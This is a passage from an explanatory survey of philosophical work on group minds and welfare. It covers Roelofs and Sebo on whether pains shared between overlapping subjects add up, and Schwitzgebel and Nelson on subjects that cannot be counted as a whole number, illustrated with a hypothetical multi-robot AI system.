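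Suppose the shared sensation is worth −2 by itself and also produces unshared suffering worth −8 in each of you. The total is −2 − 8 − 8 = −18, close to the −20 for two people with separate pains. In a cloud of subjects that share almost everything, the total stays close to the −10 for a single person.

This proposal makes sense of both intuitions, but it depends on the claim that valence comes from the wider mind. The fact that people sometimes enjoy frightening films or painful exercise supports this claim, but other pains seem bad whatever else is going on. Roelofs and Sebo reply that even these might not bother someone whose mind was different enough, for example after intensive training in meditation. They acknowledge that neuroscience could prove them wrong about how valence works.

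Another objection is that pains are bad only because they are bad *for* someone, so we should count sufferers rather than pains. Roelofs and Sebo answer that their view takes sufferers into account, because most of a pain's badness lies in how it affects the rest of a subject's experience.

If a firm inherited its packer's headache, the headache might ruin her day but make almost no difference to the firm's experience. It would then count roughly once in total welfare, mostly because of its effect on her. The proposal also suggests that a whole's welfare is more likely to differ from its parts' welfare when the parts are many and small. A whole might be content even if each of a million tiny parts were unhappy, but it could hardly be content if both its halves were miserable.

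### Must there be a whole number of subjects?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, question whether subjects can always be counted. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences all unified with one another, and borrow a thought experiment from Roelofs in which two separate conscious brains are joined, one neural connection at a time, until there is a single subject. If the number of subjects changes from two to one, it must do so either suddenly or gradually. A sudden change would mean that adding one tiny connection turned two subjects into one, which they find implausible. They conclude that somewhere along the way there is neither exactly one subject nor exactly two. Roelofs avoids this conclusion by holding that every collection of things is a subject, so the number never changes.

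They apply the same reasoning to an imaginary AI system made up of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processors. If the connections between them are rich enough, the whole system might be one subject with many bodies. If the connections are sparse, there might be 201 subjects, or 200 if the orbiting computer isn't conscious. In between, there may be no definite number. A count of 101, for example, would be misleading, because the system would be nothing like 101 separate people.

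Many people will object that they can't imagine such an in-between state. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this is an unfair test. We imagine experiences by bringing them together in one mind, so we can't imagine partly unified experiences this way. A creature whose own imagination was only partly unified might be able to imagine them.

They also consider that the number of subjects might stay whole if two overlapping fields of experience always count as two subjects, just as two overlapping sets are still two sets. But suppose two fields share a million experiences and differ only in that one includes a faint green dot and the other a faint red one. Counting two subjects here seems wrong, since the system would think and act almost exactly like a single subject.

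This gives a further reason to count states rather than subjects. If a robot in the half-connected system has a painful leg, we can ask how bad the pain is and what else it spoils without first deciding whether the system contains one subject or 201. But counting states doesn't remove all the vagueness. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that there seems to be no single right way to divide experience into separate pieces. And if a pain's badness depends on the mind around it, how bad the robot's pain is may depend on how closely its experiences are joined to those of the other robots, which the half-connected system leaves unclear.
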